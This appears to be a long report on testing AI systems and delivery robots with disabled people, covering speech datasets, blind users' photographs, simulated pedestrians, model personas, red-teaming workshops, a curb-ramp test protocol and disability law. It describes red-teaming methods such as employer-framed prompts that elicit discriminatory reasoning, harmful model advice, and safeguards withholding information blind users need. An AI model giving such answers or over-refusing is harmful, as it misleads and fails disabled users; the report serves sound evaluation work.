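If 323 recordings come from ten people, and the correlation between recordings from the same person (r) is 0.5, they give about as much information as 19 independent recordings. The margin of error then grows from 5 points to about 20.

In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) tested speech recognisers by character error rate, which works like word error rate but counts letters. Their panel of 41 speakers included only four people who had had a stroke, though those four made 508 recordings. The adapted recogniser's error rate for this group was 8.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 3 to 17 percent. Before adaptation, the interval was 7 to 51 percent. They found that many apparent improvements on the panel were smaller than this uncertainty, and that these gains rarely carried over to other speakers.

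### Recordings by people with speech disabilities

The Speech Accessibility Project is the largest recent effort to collect speech recordings from disabled people. The University of Illinois leads it, with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It began with people who had Parkinson's disease and later added people with ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a history of stroke.

The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reports that it had difficulty recruiting at first because potential participants had not heard of it or did not trust it, and some had had bad experiences with research. It turned to nearly 15 organisations that already served the people it wanted to recruit. They referred 4,500 people, of whom nearly 2,000 enrolled. Staff from some of the organisations acted as mentors, and the project changed its prompts and recording software to suit each condition.

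Participants in the Speech Accessibility Project record at home on their own devices. They read commands and sentences aloud and answer questions such as how they would spend a rainy day. According to the project's *Frequently asked questions*, each person receives $180 in Amazon vouchers for 600 recordings, in three instalments, and a caregiver who helps can receive up to $90. At that rate, paying 323 people would cost about $58,000, a modest sum for a large technology company, though caregivers, mentors and transcription would add to it.

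The Speech Accessibility Project's current release contains 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people, and about 65 organisations use it, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*. In May 2026 the project also began recruiting people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing, through the nonprofit AImpower.org and Gallaudet University.

Training on the recordings has improved speech recognition. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a recogniser that got 3.4 percent of words wrong for typical speakers and 36.3 percent wrong for 42 people with Parkinson's disease. Further training on recordings from 211 other people with the disease lowered the error rate for the 42 people to 23.7 percent.

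*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition the project then held. Twenty-two teams submitted recognisers, and the organisers tested them on speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. They scored each transcript against two references, one with hesitations and one without, and kept the better score. The best entry got 8.1 percent of words wrong, compared with 17.8 percent for Whisper large-v2, the best of the unadapted recognisers. The newer Whisper large-v3 got 22.8 percent wrong, so upgrading a general-purpose recogniser doesn't necessarily help these speakers.

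### Who is missing from the recordings

About three quarters of the speech in that competition came from people with Parkinson's disease, because the project had recruited only them for most of the recording period. The final test set of 50 speakers included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for the organisers to report results for these groups separately, so readers can learn little about them from the headline figure of 8.1 percent.

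The second competition, in 2026, corrected this by oversampling. Its two hidden test sets together contain 66 speakers with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 who had had a stroke and 13 with Parkinson's disease, according to Nguyen and colleagues. When they weighted their own panel's results to match these proportions, the same recogniser's character error rate rose from 6.1 to 6.8 percent. Their best entry scored 7.8 percent on one of the hidden sets, about half the official baseline of 15.3 percent. However, entrants receive only an overall score for the hidden sets, so they can't tell which groups their systems serve badly.

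Severity also needs attention, because a set can include hundreds of people with dysarthria but very few whom a listener would struggle to understand. Speech therapists rated some of the project's recordings on a seven-point scale, and *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that the intelligibility ratings cluster heavily at the mildest level.

An evaluation set can also make a system look more accurate than it is by repeating sentences from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues tested an adapted speech recogniser on 124 new speakers. It got 2.6 percent of characters wrong in sentences that other people had said in training and 6.4 percent wrong in new ones. Before the extra training, the recogniser had done worse on the familiar sentences than on the new ones, so the familiar sentences were not inherently easier. For the speakers who were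 hardest to understand, the error rate was 16 percent over all recordings, most of which used familiar sentences, and 31 percent on new sentences alone. Someone who uses a voice system to write messages needs to know the error rate on new sentences.

Most of this work is in English. *Disordered Speech Data Collection* describes how Google's earlier Project Euphonia collected more than a million recordings from more than 1,000 people with impaired speech. For other languages, *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages* (Salihs, Wiafe and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that local groups can follow. The team used it to create the first open collection of impaired speech in Akan, a language of Ghana.

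### Photographs taken by blind people

The closest equivalent for images is VizWiz, a collection that grew out of a service that blind people used to send photographs to sighted helpers. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI models could identify the household products, such as soup tins and skin cream, in 1,859 of these photographs.

The best model was right on 98 percent of the photographs that were sharp, upright and well framed. Its accuracy fell to 75 percent on photographs with a quality problem such as blur, and to 69 percent on those with several. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The source of the photographs still matters, because a test using a shop's own product pictures would have missed the drop in accuracy.

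Earlier researchers often excluded such photographs or treated them as edge cases, although they make up a large share of what blind people take. Garg and colleagues cite a study in which only 46 percent of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible. Illegible photographs have no correct caption, but they still belong in the test, because a model should tell the user that the label is unreadable and should lose points if it guesses the medicine's name.

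VizWiz contains photos that blind people took when they wanted a question answered. It is therefore a good test for software that describes images, but it doesn't show blind pedestrians as a car's sensors would record them.

### Actors in a car park

Filming disabled people in traffic is slow and can be dangerous, so researchers often use actors. Liu and colleagues filmed graduate students in place of real users of mobility aids for the *PMMA* dataset, which contains more than 28,000 images from three sessions lasting 35 minutes in total.

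Acting made it possible to film someone pushing an empty wheelchair, someone pushing an occupied one and someone resting on a walker, and to label each as a separate category. A street camera might take months to record enough of these cases. The distinctions are useful because a person pushing an empty wheelchair may sit down in it, and a person resting on a walker may start walking again.

The set contains much less variety than its number of images suggests. The longer of the two test clips has 7,770 labelled appearances of cane users, but they come from only three continuous tracks, each following one person through the scene. Treating these labels as independent examples would therefore make a detector's score look far more certain than it is.

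More actors would add variety, but they would not reproduce the habits of people who use a wheelchair every day. To find out whether those missing habits matter, researchers could film a smaller number of disabled people doing the same things and check whether the system scores differently on them. If it does, engineers should not rely on the results from actors.

### Simulated streets

Simulation offers even more control. *DiverSim*, by Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues, presents a program that generates street scenes with a game engine. Users choose the weather, the lighting and the proportion of pedestrians with each mobility aid. The software labels every pedestrian automatically, including any a human annotator might overlook.

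The researchers generated 1,000 images of a sunny pedestrian crossing, with the mobility aids in roughly equal numbers, and used them to test a small version of YOLOv5 that had learned from ordinary photographs. The share of pedestrians it found was similar for everyone except wheelchair users:

| Mobility aid | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| White cane | 74.2% | 25.8% |
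| Walking stick | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| Crutches | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Wheelchair | 51.3% | 48.7% |

The detector had only one label for people, so the score for white canes does not mean that it recognised the cane. The figures also leave out the smallest, most distant pedestrians.

The detector missed 29 percent of simulated pedestrians with no mobility aid, which suggests that the graphics caused some of the misses. The researchers acknowledge that simulated images differ from real ones. The comparison between groups is more informative than the absolute rates because everyone appeared in the same kind of scene, but it could mislead if the simulated wheelchairs look less realistic than the simulated people on foot. X-World's detector scores also changed sharply between simulated and real images.

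Simulation is most useful for combinations of conditions that testers can't collect. Four mobility aids, in daylight or darkness and in dry weather or rain, make 16 combinations. Collecting 323 examples of each would require 5,168 pedestrians, but a simulator can produce these examples overnight. It can also repeat a scene with only the mobility aid changed, which isn't possible on a real street.

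DiverSim's simulated pedestrians move only in ways that somebody has recorded or programmed. Its crutch users follow motion-capture recordings, but its developers wrote the white-cane movement directly in code. A simulated wheelchair user will push backwards with her feet only if a developer knows that some people do, so developers can't use the simulator to discover that hazard, only to test it once they know about it. Disabled people could supply the recorded movements and the list of situations to test.

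### AI models that play disabled users

The cheapest way to represent disabled people in an evaluation is to give a general AI model an instruction such as "You have low vision", but the best available test shows that this doesn't work well, even with recent models. Companies could ask such a model to try a website or judge whether a sign is readable.

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compared three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol) with published measurements of real people. Its main innovation was to also compare each model with a simple rule, because a model can seem to imitate a person just by repeating a number from their description, such as the size of the smallest letter they can read on an eye chart.

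This happened in a reading test based on 56 people with low vision. Some could identify single letters but needed much larger print to read a sentence, which is common when disease damages the centre of the retina. The models' answers mostly didn't reflect this difference. The reading limit Gemini gave was within one chart line of the stated letter score for 50 of the 56 people. None of the models predicted the real limits better than simply assuming that people can read print as small as the letters they can identify, which was wrong by one and a half chart lines on average.

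Models did no better with colour blindness. Chen described a type of colour blindness to them, asked them to arrange coloured caps by hue, and counted how many of 60 arrangements showed the confusions typical of that type. A textbook formula scored 60, and the models scored 44, 37 and 13. When Chen gave no description and instead altered the colours to match what a colour-blind person sees, the models scored between 54 and 59. Altering the images also worked better than a description for poor sight. When told that they had extremely poor sight, 14 models still named between 84 and 98 percent of objects in clear photographs, whereas people who saw photographs with the equivalent blur did no better than chance. Blurring the photographs lowered every model's accuracy, and for half of the models the drop was about as large as it was for people.

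Altering the input is therefore better than describing a disability, but it doesn't reproduce individual people's performance. A filter built from each low-vision reader's measurements gave roughly the right average in most models, though its predictions for individual readers were one to two chart lines less accurate than those of the simple rule.

The subtitle test shows that a model can match a group's preference by accident. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two lines of subtitles to three, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English viewers. Every model preferred two lines, whichever viewers it was imitating. A designer who tested only the deaf persona would have found perfect agreement and might have trusted the model on the next question. In seven comparisons, groups of human viewers differed clearly in ways that a model could fairly have been expected to reproduce, but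 none of the personas reproduced any of these differences.

In *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar limits in an older model, GPT-4o. They asked 40 people with low vision multiple-choice questions about photographs, then had the model answer as each person. Its answers matched theirs 59 percent of the time, whether or not it was given information about their sight. The participants answered 60 percent of the questions correctly, so much of the agreement probably came from questions that both they and the model got right. Agreement rose to 70 percent when the model was given both a description of the person's vision and an example of that person's answers, but a company would have to find a disabled participant to get that example.

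The models have some relevant knowledge. When Chen asked them to estimate how blur would affect people's accuracy, rather than to respond as if they saw the blur themselves, their estimates captured 80 to 98 percent of the real effect. A team could reasonably ask a model to list likely barriers before a test with disabled people. But such estimates describe a whole group, and some of Chen's other tests produced large errors that nobody could have spotted without human data.

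Software can also operate real assistive technology. *ScreenAudit* (2025) describes a tool that moves through a phone app with a screen reader and has a language model check the output. If a button has no label, the screen reader's output will show it, regardless of how accurately the model represents blind people. The tool can find a missing label, but it can't determine whether a person would be confused or give up.

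### Grouping people by function and equipment

Disaggregated results depend on how testers divide people up. Medical diagnosis is a weak guide to how well a machine will work for someone, though it is the obvious way to group people and projects often recruit through organisations for particular conditions. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026) tried to identify the diagnoses of 2,928 speakers, some of them healthy, from measurements of their consonants. The method picked the right group out of six 40 percent of the time. Its average accuracy across the groups was 29 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing. A method that used more features of speech might do better, but people with the same diagnosis clearly don't all sound alike.

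Nguyen and colleagues' results show how much severity matters. Before further training, their recogniser's error rates ranged from about 8 to 21 percent across the five conditions. When they grouped speakers by how accurately a different recogniser transcribed their speech, the range on new sentences was 2 to 52 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of this grouping, because sorting people by one recogniser's errors will also tend to separate them by another's. The grouping still identifies the people who need help more directly than a diagnosis does.

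Testers can instead use whatever affects the interaction:

| System | Features to record |
|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Width and turning space of the mobility aid; ability to go over a curb; ability to see or hear the robot |
| Driverless car | Mobility aid; seated or standing; usual speed and direction of movement |
| Voice system | Intelligibility; loudness; length of pauses and blocks |
| Computer-use agent | Screen reader, magnifier, voice control or switch; keyboard or mouse |

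These groups help engineers find the cause of a failure. If a voice system fails people with long pauses, engineers know to check how it decides that someone has finished speaking. A failure among people with Parkinson's disease is harder to trace, because it could come from quiet speech, fast speech or something else. The Speech Accessibility Project already has a start on such groups, because its therapists rate a sample of recordings for features including inappropriate silences and variable speed. Diagnosis is still useful as an additional label, especially for conditions such as ALS in which speech changes over time.

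Large differences remain within any group. Natalie's participants all had low vision, but their individual scores ranged from 0 to 99 percent. Nineteen used screen readers, 14 used screen magnifiers and two used braille devices.

In the Speech Accessibility Project's first competition, the winning recogniser had a mean error rate of 9.6 percent across speakers with Parkinson's disease, with a standard deviation of 14 points. A system that worked well for nine speakers, with 5 percent error, but was useless to a tenth, with 50 percent error, would produce almost the same figures. Testers should also report how many people in each group fall below a usable standard. Nguyen and colleagues found that several changes that made no difference overall worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers.

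### Privacy and consent

The details that make a test informative can also identify people. A city with 100,000 adults would have about 2,300 wheelchair users. If one in 200 of them pushed backwards with their feet (an illustrative figure), that would be about 12 people. Dividing them by sex and six age bands would leave about one person in each category. If a dataset listed all these details, a neighbour could work out exactly who took part, even without names.

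Removing the unusual detail would protect her, but it would also defeat the purpose of including her. Similarly, software that disguises a voice in a recording may smooth out the slurring or hesitation that the test is meant to measure. Published summaries can also leave out necessary detail. The scores Chen used were averages for each type of colour blindness, so Chen could not check whether a model matched any individual.

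Privacy law can also limit who is in a dataset. The Speech Accessibility Project, which is based in Illinois, excludes residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington because of those states' privacy laws. About 15 percent of the US population lives in those three states. The exclusion probably has little effect on how well the dataset represents slurred speech, but it would matter more for a dataset in which local streets or services affected the results.

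Photographs create risks for people who never agreed to take part. Garg and colleagues note that blind people may capture private material in the background without knowing it. Someone has to check the images before release, and that person sees any private material in them. Participants also need to know who will use their data. The Speech Accessibility Project has mentors who guide people through consent. It shares recordings, without names, with its corporate sponsors and with others who sign an agreement that allows commercial use. Someone who is happy to help improve a voice assistant may not want an insurer to use the same recordings to detect illness, so a consent form should name the permitted uses and let people refuse some of them. If a participant later withdraws, deleting their recordings does not undo what a company's model has already learned from them.

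Restricting access also has drawbacks. *Market shaping via digital public infrastructure for assistive technology* reports that many accessibility datasets are hard to find or "available on request", which makes research harder to repeat and turn into products.

A good compromise for testing is to give engineers their system's score without the recordings, since the score is all they need. In the project's first competition, teams sent their recognisers to a private server that held the test speech and received only the results. This protects the speakers and stops teams from tuning their systems to the test. The server could also report results by function and severity, as long as each group was large enough that no one person could be identified. But this only works if developers submit their systems. Researchers testing a commercial product without its maker's cooperation still need recordings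 to play to it.

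## How can disabled people take part in red-teaming and field trials?

An evaluation set can measure only the failures its designers thought to include. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, can find others. Haben Girma's informal trial of a delivery robot in Mountain View was a small example.

Fixed tests are also more controlled than real use. Kodandaram and colleagues point out that benchmarks for computer-use agents rely on well-formed instructions and controlled starting points. In their study of the OLLA agent, blind participants worded commands their own way, and those commands covered 304 different tasks.

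*Reality Check* (2025) describes public red-teaming, in which ordinary people try a system under controlled conditions, as a way to widen the range of risks that experts test. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers should examine the organisation around a product and not just collect "gotcha" flaws. In Pittsburgh, such testers would have asked who checked the waiting points on Starship's map and who answered when a blocked pedestrian complained.

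### What disabled testers know

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which eight blind or low-vision people tried a ChatGPT feature that answers spoken questions about what a phone's camera shows. When a man who had been blind since birth asked it to read a label, it told him to angle the object to reduce the glare. He said he wasn't sure how. A sighted tester would probably have tilted the object without noticing that the instruction was hard to follow without sight.

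He eventually got the label read, and the feature was often useful when the scene was still. But it also confirmed things that were wrong, gave inaccurate distances and sometimes asked participants to check something by eye. It kept responding as if they could see, even after they had explained that they couldn't. The software dates from December 2024, so newer versions may behave differently.

Disabled people also know which errors matter most to them. *Cripping AI* (2026) gives the example of restroom signs, which an average accuracy score would count the same as any other object. It points out that safeguards can withhold information blind people need, such as who is in front of them. A tester who can see the person might record the refusal as a success.

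### Failures that automated checks missed

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes how Microsoft red-teamed language models with disabled people. More than 100 took part in five one-hour online workshops. The team used their experiences to draw up 12 categories of harm, including dangerous advice and pity. Disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't recognise as a real harm. Participants also suggested ways to provoke failures, such as asking a question from an employer's point of view. This could draw out discriminatory reasoning that the model avoided when a disabled person asked directly.

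The team put 175 prompts to three models. Two raters from a group of four with experience of disability judged each of the 525 responses, and a fifth settled disagreements. They classed 23.6 percent of the responses as harmful. Even ordinary questions led to harmful answers 13.9 percent of the time. In one answer, the advice to a blind person was to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done.

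Two automated filters caught only 1 and 2 percent of the harmful responses, but they are designed to detect hate speech and similar content, not bad cooking advice. The fifth rater, who had red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability, is a closer comparison. In each of the 143 disputed cases, one of the two original raters had called the response harmful, and the fifth rater agreed with that judgment in 57 (40 percent). Kim and colleagues report that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms, but with only one such rater, the study can't separate the effect of lived experience from that of personal strictness.

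Microsoft also makes Phi-4, the model with the lowest rate of harmful responses, at 16 percent. The raters didn't know which model had produced each response, but a Microsoft team had written the prompts.

A capable AI model might be a better judge than a filter. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers to questions a blind person might ask about walking routes, objects and manual tasks. They asked seven models which of 12 kinds of error each answer contained. GPT-5.4 did best, identifying 52.6 percent of single errors. It had two guesses per answer, so random guessing would have scored about 17 percent. The two strongest judges had particular trouble with answers that omitted important evidence, contradicted themselves or should have asked the user for more information.

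GPT-5.4 also chose its own answer over the reference answer in 94.2 percent of comparisons, although some of its answers may have been better. Newer models may be more reliable judges.

Other results are more favourable to AI judges. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and an open model agreed closely with human annotators, but they only had to check responses for specified features, such as stereotypes. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama rated ableist comments much as disabled people did, while Gemini underrated the harm and Claude overrated it. AI judges may therefore be more useful for applying categories that people have already defined than for noticing that an answer has left something out.

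DisaBench, VIABLE and the ChatGPT study support including disabled testers, but they don't show how many extra failures a company would find by doing so. To measure that directly, researchers would need to give disabled and non-disabled testers the same product for the same number of hours and compare the failures they found, which none of the three did.

### What laboratories and robot companies disclose

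The GPT-4V system card, OpenAI's 2023 report on the abilities, risks and safety tests of a model that interprets images, describes a trial by Be My Eyes, a service for blind people. From March to early August 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested a tool that used the model to describe photographs. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. Few academic studies could match that scale, but the number of testers does not show how often the descriptions were wrong.

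OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that listen and respond continuously, determining during a pause whether to answer or keep listening. Internal and external red-teamers tested the models before safety training and in two later rounds, in categories that included childlike voices and impersonation. Callers who stutter need a different test, which would check whether the model waits through a silent block.

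Starship's claim to have tested with British disability organisations and Serve's promise of an accessibility council were less specific. TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon* reports that the makers of a GPS app for blind people called the robots a "major step forward" for safety. A city needs to know who tested the robots, which equipment they used, what went wrong and what the company fixed, and a promise or an endorsement doesn't provide that information.

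Companies can also fund outside testing. Zoom gave a small cash grant to an Accessibility Bias Bounty Challenge, according to its page *Humane Intelligence*. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence, which ran the challenge, describes its bounties as data science challenges, so they may attract programmers more than the people who encounter the failures in daily life.

### Designing robots together

Disabled people can also contribute before there is a product to test. The interviews with 15 people about pavement robots, described earlier, were the first part of the study *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024). The researchers also interviewed eight roboticists, half from companies and half from universities, and then held four 90-minute video workshops, each with one disabled person and one roboticist.

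Each pair imagined a public robot that put accessibility first, while a facilitator sketched it. They then picked cards describing situations, such as the robot bumping into someone's mobility aid, and worked out how it should respond. All the pairs proposed something other than a better food-delivery robot: a carrier that follows its user with heavy items, a robot that fetches groceries from high shelves, a guide that escorts people across roads and stops cars, and a snow plough for pavements.

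The disagreements revealed needs that the roboticists had not expected. Adrianne (a pseudonym), who uses a power wheelchair, said a human helper could fetch five grocery items in about 20 minutes. The roboticist admitted that a robot would be slower. Adrianne said she disliked inconveniencing people when she needed help, so she wouldn't mind a robot that took three times as long, even though an engineer who measured only speed would have judged it a failure.

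In another workshop, a cane user insisted that the cargo carrier be able to adjust its height, because bending or stretching to reach a control could make her lose her balance. Her partner worried that a robot changing shape would frighten older people, but the feature stayed in the design.

These robots exist only as sketches. The four disabled participants were aged 21 to 40, and three of them used power wheelchairs, so the designs may not suit older people or people who use other mobility aids. Some of the proposals apply directly to delivery robots. Other pedestrians could move the cargo carrier out of the way when its user was absent, and one roboticist suggested requiring robots to change their plan when someone approaches a curb ramp.

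### A worked test at a curb ramp

Suppose a city wants to test a delivery robot at a curb ramp before it grants a permit. It recruits, say, 24 people, three for each of eight ways of getting around: manual wheelchairs pushed by hand, manual wheelchairs moved with the feet, power wheelchairs, scooters, walkers, crutches or walking canes, white canes, and guide dogs. At least one tester is deaf-blind. They all bring the equipment they use every day.

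The city also chooses a ramp in middling condition, because people who use different mobility aids are most likely to experience such a ramp differently. In *Accessibility for Whom?*, Li, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) showed pictures of pavement barriers to 190 people who used canes, walkers, scooters or wheelchairs. Cane users were more likely to think they could get past, while scooter users were more likely to see a problem. The groups mostly agreed about mild and severe barriers but differed about those in between.

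The trials take place on a closed road and vary four conditions:

- The tester comes up from the road, goes down from the pavement, or passes along the top of the ramp.
- The robot is waiting to cross, arriving at the same time as the tester, or stopped by a software fault.
- It is day or night.
- The robot's network connection is working or lost.

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Each tester does 12, so the three people in each group cover all 36. The city gets 288 trials, eight for each combination. Staff without mobility aids repeat the same 36, which helps to distinguish problems caused by ordinary crowding from those that affect particular groups.

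The scripted trials take about an hour. For another half-hour, testers try whatever they like, such as reversing towards the robot, stopping on the ramp or asking for three robots at once. If they find a new kind of failure, the city adds it to the script. The session lasts 90 minutes, the longest that Kim and colleagues allowed for their raters.

Observers use these measures and limits:

| Measure | What observers record | Limit in every trial |
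|---|---|---|
| Contact | Any touch between the robot and a tester, mobility aid or dog | None |
| Time blocked in the road | Seconds a tester waits in the road because of the robot | 0 |
| Time blocked on the pavement | Seconds before a gap opens that is wide enough for the tester | 5 |
| Distance forced into the road | Extra distance a tester travels in the road to get around the robot | 0 |
| Ability to make the robot move | Seconds from the tester's request until the path is clear | 5 |

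Testers must be able to make the robot move without a phone or a network connection, since a remote operator can't help a robot that has lost its connection. The robot needs both a button that a seated person can reach and a voice command, because a blind person may not find the button and a voice system may not understand someone with dysarthria.

A robot whose motors fail on the ramp cannot meet the five-second limit, so the city tests that case separately by timing how long the company takes to remove the robot. The city might set a limit of 15 minutes for removal.

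The robot has to pass with every group. If it passes 286 of the 288 trials (99.3 percent), but both failures involve scooter users coming up from the road at night with the network down, it fails the test. The company then has to fix the fault and repeat all the trials, because a fix such as moving the robot's waiting point could put it in someone else's way. Even a perfect result can't rule out rarer failures, since only 24 people took part.

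Any tester can stop a trial without giving a reason. A panel of two disabled people chosen by local disability organisations and a safety engineer from the city decides whether the robot has passed. The company can present evidence but has no vote. The panel can also suspend the service later if a robot leaves someone stranded in the road. The University of Pittsburgh's quick pause of Starship's tests showed that a fast suspension is practical.

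If the robot passes, a few units run on public streets for a month while testers make their usual journeys. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes a walk-along study of robots in crowded city streets. Disability organisations could use this method to follow commercial robots without the company's cooperation, but they could not disconnect a robot from its network or choose where it stops.

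### Changes for voice and computer-use agents

For a voice agent, the testers would include people who stutter, people with dysarthria or aphasia, and deaf people who call through a relay interpreter. The script would vary how people speak, with a block on the first word, a long pause or a correction halfway through. Testers would speak while the agent was listening, talking or transferring them, on both good and bad lines.

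Observers would count how often the agent cut callers off or took a wrong action, and measure how long callers took to reach a person. To pass, the agent would have to get confirmation before every irreversible action and let every caller reach a person within, say, two minutes. Testers would repeat the calls after each update, because a new model may handle pauses differently.

To test a computer-use agent, disabled testers would use their own screen readers, magnifiers, voice control or switches, but dummy accounts and payment details. The script would have the agent stop halfway, lose its connection or wrongly report success. Observers would record whether the tester noticed the problem, stopped the agent and restored the original document. The agent would pass only if every tester could stop it before it made a payment.

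A longer trial on everyday tasks would follow, as in the OLLA study. Testers would note the tasks they decided not to give the agent, since those don't appear in its logs. They would review the recordings before engineers saw them, because screenshots from a personal computer can contain private material.

### Objections to testing with disabled people

A group of eight or 24 people will miss some failures, but even a small test is worth running because a single well-documented failure is enough to show that a robot needs more work. Larger groups are feasible when people can take part online. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) collected ratings of harmful comments from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India.

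The physical danger to testers is harder to dismiss, because a collision could injure them or break a wheelchair they depend on. Engineers should first run every trial with an empty, weighted wheelchair, and bring in people only if the robot never touches it. Two researchers accompanied each of Chang's participants and stepped in when necessary. At the ramp, one of the two staff members could carry a remote stop switch. The company should also insure the testers and immediately supply a replacement for any wheelchair the robot damages. Some risk remains, but without a test, pedestrians who never agreed to any risk would face more of it on a road with traffic.

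Red-teaming can also be distressing. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that people who test AI can feel that it is evaluating them. Kim and colleagues let raters skip material that upset them.

Companies may invite disabled people mainly for appearances. A roboticist in Han's study said that showing officials how disabled people responded could help win approval. Han and colleagues warn that companies could use accessible features to justify putting robots on pavements. Pay is also often low. Han's participants received a $20 gift card for a 90-minute workshop, about $13 an hour, while Chang's received $50 plus travel costs for two hours.

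*Disabled people urge role in AI design to improve access* (Tarre, 2026) reports a UK poll of 1,032 disabled adults in which 40 percent chose direct involvement in design and testing as a key way to make AI more accessible. The best safeguard against token involvement is to pay testers professional rates and give them real authority, including the power to fail the product and publish their findings. Paying 24 testers $75 an hour for three hours, including preparation and rest, would cost $5,400.

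No single tester can speak for all disabled people. Kim's raters disagreed on 27 percent of responses, and each tended to give the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience. Their agreement about pity was barely better than chance. Such disagreement matters less at the ramp, where observers can time how long the robot blocked a particular person with a particular wheelchair. For matters of opinion, such as whether an answer is patronising, the people running the test should report the disagreement instead of averaging the ratings.

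Developers may also ignore what testers find. The company roboticists told Han that start-ups often lack the time or money for accessibility, and that companies tend to deal with it only after something goes wrong. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (Moharana, Buehler and Tibdewal, 2025) adds that some harms from AI don't fit existing accessibility categories, so a company's usual accessibility practices may not address them.

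Companies have commercial reasons to listen to disabled testers, since roboticists said that late changes are harder to make and that accessible features often help other customers. Those reasons may not be enough when a launch is close. A company is less able to dismiss a failure if it has publicly agreed to the limits before the test, named the person responsible for fixing faults, and accepted that it can't launch until the same testers have tried the robot again.

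## What must companies do by law, and who learns of a failure?

A company that lets a panel of disabled testers block its launch does more than most laws require. Legislators wrote much of disability law for shops, buses and taxis, so it protects customers better than pedestrians. Crash-reporting rules mostly require a report only after physical contact, so a regulator may never hear about a robot that strands someone in the road.

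### The Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) applies to private companies mainly through Title III, which bars discrimination by anyone who owns, leases or operates a place of public accommodation, such as a shop or restaurant. A delivery-robot company doesn't own or operate the pavement, and the pedestrian its robot blocks isn't trying to buy anything from it. A lawyer might argue that the robot is an extension of the restaurant whose food it carries, but whether a court would agree is uncertain.

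The city's duties are clearer. Title II covers state and local governments, and in *Barden v. Sacramento* (2002) a federal appeals court held that it applies to pavements. Federal regulations require governments to keep accessible features in working order, except during temporary interruptions for maintenance or repairs. A robot waiting on a curb ramp is not maintenance or repair, though a city would probably argue that a blockage of a few minutes is too brief to break the rule. Emily Ackerman might therefore have had a better claim against Pittsburgh, which allowed the robots, than against Starship.

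Customers have a stronger case than bystanders. Haben Girma could argue that Starship's app, which didn't work with her screen reader, was part of a service she wanted to buy. Even then, federal appeals courts disagree about whether Title III covers businesses that have no premises open to the public.

Under the Justice Department's Title III regulations, if a covered business uses an automated system to answer and direct calls, the system must work in real time for people who call through a relay service. The rule predates AI agents, but it covers interactive voice response systems, so an agent that hangs up while a relay interpreter is signing would probably break it. Callers who stutter or have dysarthria would have to rely on the ADA's more general duties.

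Federal transport rules bar taxi companies from turning away disabled people who can use an ordinary car, and from charging them more to carry their equipment. The rules don't require companies to buy wheelchair-accessible cars. A person with a folding wheelchair therefore has a right to a ride that a person with a heavy power chair may not have.

### State laws and city permits for delivery robots

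Florida's statute on delivery robots, a good example of the state laws, gives a robot on the pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian and requires it to yield to people and not interfere with them unreasonably. The robot must also carry a marker with its operator's contact details, which a blind pedestrian may be unable to find or read. A robot that sits on a curb ramp while a wheelchair user waits probably violates the duty to yield, but nothing happens until someone complains.

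Speed limits vary. Florida and Idaho have approved speeds of up to 16 kilometres per hour (about 10 miles per hour), according to Policy Options, although current robots generally reach less than half that.

City permits can add conditions, such as Chicago's requirement to report injuries. In Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026), the official who manages Santa Monica's programme says complaints are infrequent, although Coco runs 50 to 100 robots there. That is encouraging, but the number of complaints doesn't show how often robots block sidewalks. Cities are still working out what data to demand, and robot companies have been more willing to share it than driverless-car companies.

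Toronto's council took the strictest approach, banning delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes in December 2021 after the city's accessibility committee raised safety concerns. Ottawa soon restricted them too. A ban removes the hazard, but it also removes any benefit to disabled people who would like their groceries delivered.

### The European Union and Canada

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires accessibility only for high-risk systems. Article 16 requires the companies that provide them to follow two older directives, one on public-sector websites and apps and the other on consumer products and services. This requirement was due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and Council agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products.

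The Act's high-risk uses include selecting job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits and sorting emergency calls. For example, a system that sorts emergency calls would have to be accessible to a caller with dysarthria. The list does not include delivery robots or general-purpose computer-use agents. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle laws, and the Act exempts them from most of its high-risk duties, including those in Article 16.

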